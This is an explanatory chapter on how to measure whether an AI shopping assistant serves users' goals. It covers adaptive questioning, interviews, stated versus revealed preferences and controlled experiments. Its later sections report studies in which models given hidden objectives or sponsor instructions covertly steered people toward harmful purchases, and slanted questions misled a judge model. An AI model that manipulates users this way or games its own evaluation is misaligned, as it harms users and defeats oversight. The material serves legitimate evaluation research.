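*Adaptive questioning* uses each answer to choose the next question. The usual rule is to ask whichever question has the highest *expected information gain*, meaning the one whose answer should do most, on average, to reduce uncertainty about her goal. The unit is the *bit*, which is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. For a yes-or-no matter with probability *p*, the uncertainty is

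H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, use a form of the rule that is easy to calculate:

expected information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer if the goal were known.

Suppose the evaluator thinks the user's goal is equally likely to be "lowest cost" or "best camera", and asks her whether the price or the camera matters more. Suppose also that her answer is right 90% of the time, whichever goal she has. Both answers are equally likely beforehand, so the uncertainty about her answer is 1 bit. If the evaluator already knew her goal, the uncertainty would be H(0.9), or 0.47 bits, because she sometimes answers wrongly. Her answer therefore provides 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about her goal.

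We can use the same method to calculate how much information we get about her goal from watching her buy something. With β = 2, she picks the phone that fits her goal 88% of the time, so one observed choice provides 1 − H(0.88), or about 0.47 bits.

| Question or observation | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty if the goal were known | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Price or camera?", right 90% of the time | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
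| One observed choice, β = 2 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| "Do you want it to make calls?" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Black or white?" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| "Price or camera?", if "best camera" starts at 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| A second question, also right 90% of the time, after the first | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.21 |

The evaluator gains nothing from the colour question, even though the answer is unpredictable, because savers and photographers are equally likely to say "black". The last row assumes that the user's mistakes on the two questions are independent. If the evaluator just repeats the question a minute later, she will probably give the same answer, right or wrong, and the gain will be close to zero.

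A question can also be informative without affecting the verdict. Any *w* above one half makes the cheap phone the better choice for her, so it may not be worth asking whether *w* is 0.7 or 0.9. *GUIDE* (an elicitation system, unrelated to the screen-recording study of the same name) scores each question by how much it should reduce uncertainty about the ranking of the options. According to *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026), an assistant needs to ask about preferences only if no single action would suit all the preferences a person might have. An evaluator can likewise skip the question if the recommendation was bad under every candidate goal.

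Language models allow adaptive questioning without questions written in advance. In Choudhury and colleagues' method, a model suggests possible answers to the overall problem and discards any that contradict what the person has already said. It then proposes questions, estimates the gain from each and asks the best one. In games of Twenty Questions, this raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over simply telling the same models to ask questions. The discarding step matters because models such as GPT-4o often kept suggesting possibilities that earlier answers had ruled out.

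GUIDE compares several types of question on one scale, including choices between options, firm limits ("never above £300") and which of two considerations matters more. In tests with simulated investors, it made better recommendations than earlier methods after the first few questions, but mixing question types made its later recommendations less stable. GUIDE also warns that its rule for choosing questions can favour types whose calculated gains rarely appear in practice. In the phone example, the figure of 0.53 bits depends on the assumption that she answers correctly 90% of the time. The evaluator could test that assumption by asking questions with verifiable answers, such as what she paid for her last phone, although people may know their spending better than their goals.

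### Interviews led by a language model

An open interview takes the most effort and is most useful when the evaluator can't list the candidate goals in advance. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) introduced *generative active task elicitation*, in which a language model leads the interview. The model writes its own questions, adapts them to the answers, and then uses the transcript to predict what the person would want in new cases.

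Researchers recruited 388 people and gave each person five minutes with one method. For some participants, GPT-4 invented examples to judge, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open ones. Others wrote a paragraph about their preferences or labelled existing examples. The topics were which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Everyone then judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 estimated the probability of each person's answers.

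The model-led methods beat the written paragraph in most comparisons. Yes-or-no questions beat it on all three topics, although the difference wasn't always statistically significant. People generally found answering the model no more demanding than writing the paragraph, and often less so. Some people also described their own preferences inaccurately in the paragraph. One person wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu".

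Li, Tamkin and colleagues also looked for signs that the interview had changed people's preferences. For each test question, they compared the share of people who said yes after an interview with the share who said yes after writing a paragraph, and found no consistent shift. This is reassuring, but the comparison would miss changes in opposite directions that cancelled out. GPT-4 was also not being used to sell anything, so the result may not hold for a model that is.

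#### Reflective dialogue

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) uses a language model to help people work out their preferences as well as report them. The aim is to build a personal *reward model*, which judges behaviour by one person's standards. The person comments on a few examples of an agent's behaviour. The language model then guesses which features she is using to judge them, suggests others, and asks whether they matter to her. She can revise her view before the system asks about the example it is least sure of. A language model then uses the whole conversation to judge new cases on her behalf.

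In one study, 21 people judged whether an agent picking apples was behaving respectfully towards its neighbours. Personal reward models built using reflective dialogue had a balanced accuracy of 68%, compared with 59% without the dialogue. In another study, nine people judged dilemmas for a self-driving car, and balanced accuracy was 65% with the dialogue and 53% without it. Simple classifiers trained on 30 labelled dilemmas from each person reached 79% in the second study, so dialogue helps most when people disagree widely and examples are scarce.

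Several participants said that the system's suggestions had changed their definition of respect. They labelled the test cases after the dialogue, so part of the improvement could come from predicting views the system had helped to create. Blair and colleagues regard such changes as useful reflection, and they may be right. But an evaluator trying to find out what a user wanted before she used the shopping assistant needs her first answer as well as her revised one.

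#### Learning over many sessions

Assistants with memory can learn about a user gradually. *MULTISESSIONCOLLAB* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 simulated users, each of whom worked with an assistant on 20 problems from each of five sets of tasks. After every session, the assistant saved notes on the user's preferences for the next one. With this memory, Llama 3.3 70B helped users solve 46% of the problems instead of 42%, and users had to correct it about twice per session instead of three times. Most of the improvement came in the first five sessions.

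In a smaller study, 19 real people had three sessions with an assistant that had memory and three with one that didn't. By the third session, a typical coding conversation took 6 turns with memory and 10 without. Participants found the personalisation less effective when the sessions covered different kinds of task.

These preferences were about how the assistant should communicate, such as giving short answers or step-by-step explanations. The participants had adopted them for the study. An assistant could learn that a user likes short answers without learning that she is saving for a flat. If an evaluator uses an assistant's memory as evidence, it is worth checking each entry against the user's own words, because an entry such as "wants a good camera" may be the assistant's guess.

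### Do assistants ask?

The evaluator also needs to know whether the assistant under test asked the user anything useful. Older models rarely asked anything. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ambiguous questions like "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film. Most models recognised well over half of the ambiguous questions when told to judge whether a question was ambiguous, but they asked for clarification at most about 5% of the time when simply given the question.

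Later models vary more in how often they ask. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave three models office tasks with missing information and a tool for asking about it. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When the first two asked, they did so about halfway through the task on average.

That is usually too late to find out the goal. In a separate experiment, Gulati and colleagues supplied the missing information at fixed points during the task. On one set of tasks, the model had a 0.40 chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts if it never learned the goal, and a 0.78 chance if it learned the goal a tenth of the way through. By 70% of the way through, learning the goal made no difference. The shopping assistant should therefore ask about budget before it recommends anything, because asking at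 the checkout may help very little.

Newer models can also ask too often. Li, Lin and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude 5 Sonnet problems such as choosing an apartment for a group when one member's preference is partly unknown. GPT-6 Astra made the right decision about whether to act, ask or propose changing the requirements in 93% of cases. Of its 321 errors, 303 came on problems where it already had enough information to act, as did 468 of Claude 5 Sonnet's 551. But the instructions listed asking as an option, so these results don't show how often the models would ask unprompted.

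In shopping, the bigger problem is that assistants fail to find out what users need. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, with simulated shoppers who revealed a requirement only when asked about it. The shoppers had seven such requirements on average, and the models discovered only 31% of them, even with no limit on questions. The number of questions a model asked was a poor guide to how much they helped. In simulated telecom support, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. An evaluator should therefore record what the assistant learned before it made a recommendation, and not give it credit just for asking.

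### Preferences that the question creates

Sometimes the user has no preference until somebody asks. Psychologists call preferences that people form in response to a question or choice *constructed preferences*. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a large prize. Many chose the safer bet but put a higher selling price on the riskier one, so their preference depended on how they were asked.

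An evaluator can check whether a user has a settled preference by asking about it in two ways. If she picks the £700 phone over the £200 one but says she would pay only £100 extra for the better camera, one of her answers is wrong or she has no settled preference. The evaluator can also repeat the question perhaps a week later, before she has used either phone. A changed answer suggests that she made up the first one on the spot, unless something happened in between to change her mind. An unchanged answer is weaker evidence of a settled preference, because she may just remember what she said.

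Some people need information before they can answer. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they were pretending to buy. Every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. They could state a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. Most people buying a phone can name a budget straight away, but they may need to see sample photographs to judge the camera and an explanation to decide whether they care about security updates.

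The shopping assistants that Saracay and colleagues tested seldom gave such help. GPT-5.2 led simulated users to the right product 57% of the time when they could answer any question, and 28% of the time when they needed examples or explanations to answer questions about some of their preferences. None of the five models typically explained technical features.

### Interviewers that lead the user

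Examples and explanations also make it easier to lead someone to an answer. *SparkMe* (2026), a paper on automated interviewing, defines a leading question as one that introduces new content, contains a presupposition or evaluates the person's answer. In an interview about choosing a phone, examples might be, in that order, "Have you thought about how your holiday photos will look?", "How much extra would you pay for a better camera?" and "That sounds sensible." By this definition, all the help that Saracay and colleagues recommend is leading, because it introduces new content.

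A reasonable compromise is to do the interview in two stages. In the first, the interviewer asks only open questions and records the answers. In the second, every user sees the same examples and explanations about both phones, with the order varied as the written standard requires. The evaluator keeps the two sets of answers apart because the first is better evidence of what the user wanted when she came to the shop, while the second is closer to what she would endorse with more information.

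The shopping assistant shouldn't conduct this interview. It could steer her answers towards the phone it recommended, which would make the recommendation seem to fit her goals. The interviewer should be a different system, preferably from another company, that doesn't know what the assistant recommended. Another model can then read the transcript and flag leading questions, as in SparkMe.

An independent interviewer can still be biased. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) reports that models differ in which information they tend to pursue, which shapes the interview. One model might keep returning to money while another asks about hobbies. The evaluator can randomly assign users to two different interviewers and compare the goals that emerge. A human could interview a small sample as a further check. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) cites research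 in which interviews led by language models produced answers comparable to those from human-led ones at much lower cost. However, human interviewers in another study worried about privacy and missed nonverbal cues.

### Wording, politeness and fatigue

Users may answer differently depending on how the evaluator presents the same facts. In 1982, Barbara McNeil and colleagues found that more people preferred surgery for lung cancer when told the chance of surviving it than when told the equivalent chance of dying. A phone may likewise sound better when users hear its monthly price instead of its full price. The evaluator can show half the users each version. The evaluator can also vary the order of the questions, since someone who has just talked about her deposit will probably care more about price. If the answers depend on the version, the evaluator should report the difference instead of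 only averaging the answers.

Users may also say what they think the interviewer wants to hear, or tend to say yes. *Reversed wording* helps detect the tendency to say yes. Suppose a user says yes automatically 40% of the time and otherwise answers truthfully. If the evaluator starts with an even prior between "lowest cost" and "good camera", and she says yes to "Is a low price what matters most?", the probability of "lowest cost" rises to 0.71. If she then also says yes to "Is a good camera what matters most?", it falls back to 0.50. If she says no to the second question, it rises to 1, because a user who cared most about the camera would always have said yes. Reversed wording doesn't help if she wants to seem careful with money, because she can answer both questions to give that impression. To detect that, the evaluator needs to observe her choices with real money or use an interviewer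 she has no reason to impress.

Long interviews make people tired and careless. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators compare conversations with the same number of questions. The annotators usually found the conversation with less worthwhile questions more tiring, while the length of the questions made little difference. They read the conversations rather than taking part, so this is only indirect evidence about fatigue. It still makes sense to drop any question that the user has already answered or that the evaluator could look up. To check for carelessness, the evaluator can repeat an early question near the end, or include a choice between two identical phones at different prices, since someone who picks the more expensive one has probably stopped reading.

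Asking can also change what people do next. In 1993, Vicki Morwitz and colleagues reported that people were more likely to buy a car or a computer if a survey had asked whether they intended to. A user who has just told an interviewer about her deposit may be harder for the shopping assistant to sway. An evaluator who asks about goals before the test should therefore ask only a random half of the users, and compare what the two halves buy.

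## When users say one thing and do another

A user might tell an interviewer that she is saving for a flat while her shopping history shows one expensive purchase after another. An evaluator who trusts her words will conclude that her £700 phone undermined her goals, while one who trusts her purchases, as economists traditionally have, will conclude that it served them.

### What choices are supposed to reveal

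Paul Samuelson proposed *revealed preference theory* in 1938. Economists at the time explained demand by assuming that people maximise utility, which nobody could measure. Samuelson wanted to start from what people buy instead. Under his theory, if the user buys the £700 phone when she could have bought the £200 one, she is taken to prefer the £700 phone. The theory also provides a test of whether she is consistent. As long as her preferences stay the same, she should never buy the £200 phone when she could also afford the £700 one. In 1967, Sydney Afriat proved that any finite record of purchases that passes a version of this test fits some utility function.

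A shopper's purchases can be consistent even if she wouldn't stand by them. Someone who gives in to every advert for a new phone passes a test of consistency as easily as someone who loves cameras. To infer her goals from her purchases, we also have to assume, sometimes wrongly, that she knew her options and would pick the one she ranks highest however the shop presented them.

*Present bias* means giving extra weight to whatever happens now, as with the gym member who never exercised. Suppose the expensive phone would give her 6 units of enjoyment on the day she gets it, while the cheap one would give her 10 units later, by letting her move into her flat earlier. If she halves the value of anything that isn't immediate, she prefers the expensive phone in the shop, by 6 to 5. A week earlier, both rewards are in the future, so she halves both and prefers the cheap phone, by 5 to 3. Her purchase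 then contradicts her plan, although she knew all the facts both times.

Habit can make a shopper reorder the same brand without looking at others. A default can add insurance that she never decided to buy, because the shop had already ticked the box. Inattention can make people act against even a strong preference. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) gives the example of American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left. They know that the traffic comes from the right, and stepping out doesn't show that they want to be run over. The shopper may also lack information, such as how long a cheap phone will last.

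### Statements can be wrong too

Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, tested whether people know what drives their choices. They used 16 short scenarios in which a project manager has to answer an email. The scenarios varied in whether the reply was urgent, whether it took much effort, whether the sender was important and whether the request was routine. Fifty people who handle email at work each saw 15 pairs of scenarios and picked the reply in each pair that they would rather have an AI draft. Afterwards they ranked the four features by importance.

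When people ranked the features, urgency came first with an average rank of 2.06, just ahead of effort at 2.18. But urgency's correlation with their choices was about zero, while effort's was 0.597. Weighting the features by people's rankings predicted 57.7% of the choices. Equal weights predicted 58.9%, and weights based on the choices themselves predicted 61.3%.

People mentioned urgency in 20% of the reasons they gave while choosing, but in 66% of the accounts they gave at the end. Lai and colleagues suggest this is because urgent emails are stressful and therefore easy to remember, and because "I had a deadline" sounds more professional than "I didn't want to think about it".

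The study is weaker evidence against asking people than its title suggests. The two average ranks were close, and the weights based on choices had an advantage because they came from the same 750 comparisons. Urgency may also have had opposite effects that averaged out to nothing. People seemed to want more help with urgent routine emails than with urgent unfamiliar ones, although this difference was not statistically significant. The "behaviour" it measured was a choice between written scenarios, with no real email to send.

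The participants were also wrong about why they chose, which is different from being wrong about what they want to achieve. The user may be wrong that price drives her purchases but right that she wants a flat. An evaluator should therefore trust her answer to "What are you saving for?" more than her answer to "What matters most to you when you buy a phone?"

### An impulsive self and a far-sighted self

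Lai and colleagues advise designers to learn from what users do instead of asking them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how this can go wrong even for a company that only wants its users to be happy. They compare such a company to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips and refills the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

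In their model, a user goes through a stream of items, such as videos or an assistant's product suggestions. Her far-sighted self gets an average value *v* from each item until she has had enough, and gives up *W*, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item, she still wants more with probability *q*. Her impulsive self reacts only to the current item, which appeals to it with probability *p*. When it does, she moves on to the next item whether or not she has had enough.

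1. She wants 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and gains *v* − *W* from each.
2. After she has had enough, she continues on impulse for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. These are worth nothing to her far-sighted self and cost *W* each.

This gives

expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

Suppose *v* is 1.5, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8. She wants five items and gains 0.5 from each, so without any impulse her total gain would be 2.5.

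| Items on offer | *p* | *q* | Expected length | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pull on the impulsive self | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Some pull | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Strong pull | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | −1.5 |
| Some pull, but she wants more of them | 0.5 | 0.875 | 9 | 3 |

Sessions average nine items in both of the last two rows, so a company that measures only session length can't tell whether it is helping or harming her.

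The loss of 1.5 in the third row applies only to a user who keeps coming back because she underestimates how long she will stay. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the far-sighted self can predict how a visit will go, and stays away if it expects a loss. With these numbers, she stops visiting once *p* passes about 0.71, when sessions average 7.5 items. The company would see her sessions get steadily longer and then lose her.

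The paper suggests surveying users after sessions of different lengths. In the model, this user's average net benefit after a ten-item session is about +2.6 if *p* is 0.5, but −1.75 if *p* is 0.8. So if people are less satisfied after longer sessions, impulse is probably keeping them there. An evaluator could compare long and short chats with the shopping assistant in the same way, though an immediate thumbs-up may only reflect the impulse. Another option is to ask users how long they had meant to stay. In the third row, for example, the user wanted five items and got nine.

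### Whether the far-sighted self is right

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the far-sighted self's preferences as the person's actual preferences. This assumption can decide whether a session counts as good or bad. In the nine-item session, it gives no value to her enjoyment of the four extra items. If that enjoyment counted and came to more than 0.375 per item, the session would count as good.

Bernheim and Rangel argue that when a person's choices conflict, we can't tell from the choices alone which one better reflects what she wants. For example, a user plans to buy the cheap phone and then buys the expensive one in the shop. One view is that her plan is the better guide because she made it away from temptation. Another is that her purchase is, because people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them, and plans made at a distance are too intellectual. Asking her in advance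 which choice she would like to follow doesn't help, because her answer is another choice made at a distance. We could then ask her to choose between that answer and her choice in the shop, and so on without end.

The evaluator therefore needs some other reason to side with the plan. Evidence that she misunderstood the price in the shop would be a good one. Another would be evidence that she wants to resist the impulse, as Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants to resist his craving, but many people are happy to buy on impulse. Plans can also be too strict. Someone who has felt guilty about money since childhood may plan never to buy anything nice, and be glad whenever she breaks the plan.

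### Evidence from social media

Social media companies have the same problem on a large scale, because they rank posts mainly by predicting what people will click on, watch or reply to. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared this kind of ranking with what users say they want. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user saw these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted more like each one.

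Twitter's experiments found that people spent more time on the site with its ranking algorithm than with a chronological timeline. But Milli and colleagues found that users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked. Those tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24) than the political tweets in the chronological timeline. They also made readers feel worse about those opponents.

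The researchers then built a third timeline from the tweets that users said they valued most. It contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more tweets that agreed with the user's existing views, so ranking by stated preferences may have a bias of its own. Users may also have been reluctant to tell a researcher that they enjoy arguments.

Engagement can even signal disapproval. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026) reports that the feed on X (formerly Twitter) amplifies engaging posts that conflict with many users' values, especially those of Democrats. This may be because Democrats reply to posts they object to and the algorithm treats the replies as interest and shows them more such posts, though the study did not test this explanation causally. Similarly, a shopper who keeps returning to the £700 phone's page because she can't believe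 the price leaves the same clicks as one who wants the phone.

A more direct test is to change what people do and see whether they are better off. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stayed off social media did not appear less happy, and some appeared happier. This is hard to explain if the time they normally spent there was a good measure of what they wanted.

Another approach is to let people describe the feed they want. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) built *Compass*, a browser extension that steers YouTube Shorts, a feed of short videos, using preferences that users write down. If someone asks for more science facts, for example, the system watches and likes such videos in the background so that YouTube recommends more of them. It also inserts matching videos itself, removes unwanted ones, and prompts users to revise their preferences as they scroll. In a ten-day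 study, eight people used Compass, and seven used a version they had to update and trigger themselves.

With Compass, videos that people had asked to see more of made up 49.3% of the feed and 58.7% of viewing time, compared with 20.3% and 21.0% in the other group. People watched more of what they said they wanted when the feed offered more of it, which suggests that some of the usual gap between what users say and what they do comes from what the feed offers. Compass users also felt more in control. They rated their scrolling as more purposeful and their time as better spent, but neither of these differences was statistically significant in such a small group.

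The study also suggests that written preferences go out of date. Compass users revised theirs 11.5 times on average. The other group made one revision in total, and one participant forgot the system existed. An evaluator who finds "saving for a flat" in a profile from last year should check whether it is still true.

### Working through a conflict

An evaluator should first check whether the user's words and actions conflict. A user who says she wants to save money might buy an expensive coat because it will last ten years, or buy expensive gifts and save on everything else. Her bank balance may show whether she is saving, since someone who puts away £500 every month is saving, whatever else she buys.

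#### Setting aside suspect choices

If there is a real conflict, the next step is to look for mistakes. Bernheim and Rangel offer a method that uses people's choices without assuming that a single true preference lies behind them. They separate the options from the circumstances of the choice, such as the time, the default and the way a shop describes each product. One option is *unambiguously chosen* over another if, in all the circumstances that count, the person never picks the second when the first is available. They prove that this ranking never goes in a circle. But if a shopper picks the cheap phone in some of those circumstances and the expensive one in others, it doesn't rank the two phones.

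The evaluator can reduce this ambiguity by setting aside choices in which the user misunderstood her options. She might have overlooked some of them, forgotten a relevant fact or misjudged the consequences. Bernheim and Rangel would accept evidence of a misunderstanding from outside the choices, such as a simple test of what she knew. They define a mistake as a suspect choice that her non-suspect choices contradict.

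Suppose a user picked the cheap phone twice when she saw full prices, and the expensive one when an advert showed only the monthly price of £35. Together, these choices don't show which phone she prefers. If she thought the payments lasted one year instead of two, the evaluator can set aside the choice she made from the advert, and the remaining choices both favour the cheap phone. If she knew the total was £840 and wanted the expensive phone anyway, the evaluator has to keep that choice, and the conflict remains.

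The evaluator should decide what makes a choice suspect before looking at what the user bought. Otherwise, any purchase that doesn't fit the evaluator's view of her goals could be dismissed as a mistake. The same test should apply to cheap purchases, since she may have bought a cheap phone only because she didn't know about the better one. Her most frequent choice isn't a reliable guide either, because she may have understood her options best on the rare occasion when she chose differently.

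#### Choices made in advance

In earlier work on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel argued that cues associated with a drug disrupt the brain's predictions of how rewarding it will be. They therefore preferred to rely on choices made away from those cues, including *precommitments*, in which a person restricts her later options. A saver might pay into an account that charges her for early withdrawals, or delete her card details from a shop's website. Precommitments are better evidence of her goals than a statement because she gives something up to make them.

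The evaluator can also let her commit in advance, for example by choosing to hide all phones above £300 before she starts shopping. If she accepts, she probably expects to be tempted and wants help resisting. If she refuses, the evaluator learns less, because she may just be confident that she can resist. She is still choosing in advance, so this method favours what she wants when planning over what she wants when shopping. Her choice can also reflect pressure from someone else, such as a partner who set up the account.

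#### Counting words and deeds together

The remaining evidence can go into a single calculation. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat almost anything a person does as a noisy choice that reveals her goal. Saying "I'm saving" is a choice among the things she could have said, and buying a phone is a choice among the things she could have bought. Each kind of signal has its own reliability, β, and the probabilities multiply:

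P(all signals | goal) = P(signal 1 | goal) × P(signal 2 | goal) × …

Suppose her goal is either lowest cost or best quality, and the evaluator initially considers them equally likely. As in the earlier phone calculations, each signal multiplies the odds on the goal it fits by e^β. If her statement has a β of 2 and each purchase has a β of 0.5, one statement counts as much as four expensive purchases. The evaluator can estimate these β values from questions with checkable answers and from shopping tasks with a known goal.

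The formula assumes that the signals are independent once the goal is known. If the same misleading price led her to make three expensive purchases in one sale, they are closer to one piece of evidence than three. A low β doesn't fix this, because it allows for random mistakes, while present bias pushes her towards the expensive option every time. Ten impulse purchases would bring the probability that she wants the lowest cost down to 0.05, even with her statement included. The evaluator should therefore remove suspect choices before multiplying. Jeon and colleagues warn that learning from a person's behaviour can do more harm than good if the model of that person is wrong.

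### The saver who buys expensive things

Suppose that before the user spoke to the assistant, she said she was saving money. In the past year she has bought six things from shops that also sold a cheaper version of each.

- Her employer paid for a laptop and a monitor, so these purchases reveal little about how she spends her own money.
- She bought a tablet from a page that had already selected the largest storage size. She doesn't know what size she has.
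- She bought headphones and a smartwatch from adverts that showed only a monthly price. She thinks each cost about half of what she is paying.
- She bought a coat after seeing the full price, and says she would buy it again.

Only the coat is a clear choice of quality over cost. She also pays into a savings account that charges for early withdrawals, and the evaluator gives this a β of 1. The table shows the probability that her goal is lowest cost, with a β of 0.5 for each purchase.

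| Evidence counted | If her words have a β of 2 | If her words have a β of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Her words alone | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Her words and all six purchases | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Her words and the coat | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Her words, the coat and the savings account | 0.92 | 0.73 |

Excluding the five purchases affects the result more than anything else in the table, so the write-up should explain why each one was excluded. If those reasons hold, the evidence favours lowest cost as her goal, even if the evaluator puts little trust in what she says, and the £700 phone probably undermined that goal.

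The answer would be different if she had paid for all six things herself after seeing the full prices. Saving might then be something she wishes she did rather than something she does. In that case, the evaluator can fall back on the test in the written standard. If she endorses the cheap phone after a day's thought, the £700 one went against her reflective aim, even though it fits how she usually shops.

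## Testing a model against goals known in advance

So far the evaluator has had to work out the user's goal after the purchase, from whatever evidence she left behind. In an experiment, the evaluator can establish the goal first:

1. Give each participant a goal, or record the one she already has.
2. Randomly send some participants to the assistant and the rest to a control condition, such as a plain list of the phones.
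3. Score what each participant chose by her own goal, and compare the groups' averages.

Nobody can observe what a particular user would have bought without the assistant. But random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so the control group's purchases indicate what the assisted group would have bought without it. The result is an average, so it can miss that an assistant helped some people while undermining others.

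### A test with nothing left to guess

The method is easiest to follow with artificial customers, because the researcher writes their goals. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, asked whether an assistant could favour a sponsor just by choosing which question to ask. Each simulated customer faces two products with three features, and has private weights for how much each feature matters to her. With feature scores on a scale from 0 to 1,

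utility = weighted sum of the three scores − (price − lowest price) / 400.

She honestly answers a single question from one model. A separate model, which isn't told who the sponsor is, then recommends a product.

In one example, headphones B are more comfortable than headphones A, A are better on another feature, which we'll call sound, and the battery life is the same. The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. Two customers both say comfort, and both get B. The first cares most about comfort and gets a utility of 0.80 from B, compared with 0.53 from A. The second cares most about sound and gets 0.52 from B, compared with 0.76 from A. The two conversations are identical, so we can tell that the assistant undermined the second customer only by checking her recorded feature weights.

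Li tested 20 pairings of products and customers twice, sponsoring one product and then the other, for a total of 40 cases. Without this swap, a sponsored product might do well simply because it was better. After neutral questions, the recommending model chose the sponsored product in 40% of cases. The figure stayed at 40% when Li told the questioning model, GPT-6 Sol, that the platform benefited from the sponsored product but that the model should stay helpful. When Li told it to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out the rival's, the figure rose to 70% and average utility fell by 0.055, with 12 cases getting worse and none getting better.

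Another model judged 20 of the conversations with slanted questions. It rated every recommendation consistent with the customer's answer, including five that reduced her utility by more than 0.05, although it identified the questions as one-sided. The customers and the attack are invented, so the figures don't indicate how often real shopping assistants do this.

### Choices in the design

With human participants, the evaluator can assign a goal, such as "you have £250 and need clear pictures of flats", or record a real one. An assigned goal leaves little doubt about what the goal is, but participants may not guard imaginary money as carefully as their own. Participants care about their real goals, but the evaluator has to measure those, which introduces errors.

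The evaluator also decides what to tell the model about the shop's interests. If the evaluator instructs the model to push the expensive phone, the test measures what effect the model can have on people. Without that instruction, it measures whether the model pushes the phone anyway. To judge a particular shop's assistant, the evaluator needs the instructions that shop actually uses.

The meaning of the result depends on the control condition. If the control group gets no information, the assistant gets credit for every useful fact it mentions. If it gets a one-sided leaflet instead, the test measures only what conversation adds to the leaflet's case. Real stakes also matter, because people may follow advice more casually when the outcome doesn't affect them.

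The evaluator can count the model's manipulative phrases, measure changes in users' beliefs, observe what users do, or score how well those actions serve their goals. Undermining concerns the last of these, which researchers have measured least.

### Experiments with people

#### Hidden objectives and assigned goals

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) came closest to measuring it in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. They asked 233 people to imagine being a user with a particular request about either a purchase or an emotional problem. The purchases were a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and clothes from an online shop. Each came with requirements, a maximum budget and four options, one of which fitted the request. The others were a suspiciously cheap product that might not exist, an over-budget product with unnecessary features, and a product whose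 subscription fees eventually exceeded the budget.

Participants rated the options, talked to GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again. In one group, GPT-4o had instructions to serve the user. In a second group, it had a hidden objective that awarded 100 points for steering the participant to one particular bad option, 50 for another bad option and none for the good one. In a third group, it had the same objective and a list of psychological tactics.

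In the purchase scenarios, participants switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the hidden objective, 59.6% with the added tactics and 28.3% with the neutral agent. (The abstract gives 62.3% for the hidden objective and 35.8% for the neutral agent.) In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 42.3%, 41.5% and 12.8%.

Subtracting the neutral agent's figure from the others leaves about 33 percentage points attributable to the hidden objective in the purchase scenarios, or 27 by the abstract's figures. The budgets make it fairly clear that these participants ended up with something worse by their assigned goals, but no one spent any money. The emotional scenarios rely more on the judgement of the researchers, who treated active problem-solving as the best response and venting as harmful. A participant who wanted to vent might disagree.

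#### Google DeepMind's nine studies

The experiments in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* were much larger, with 10,101 participants. Google DeepMind ran nine studies on public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, then either talked to Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns or turned over cards with printed arguments. Afterwards they gave their opinion again and could act on it, for example by investing bonus money instead of keeping it.

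The model always had a covert aim, such as moving the participant towards a risky fund. Under *explicit steering*, it also had instructions to use manipulative tactics. Under *non-explicit steering*, it instead had an instruction not to deceive anyone. The cards were one-sided as well.

| Outcome | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched to the promoted side | 49% | 46% | 31% |
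| Finance: switched to the promoted fund | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: invested bonus money | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: switched to the promoted supplement | 55% | 41% | 46% |

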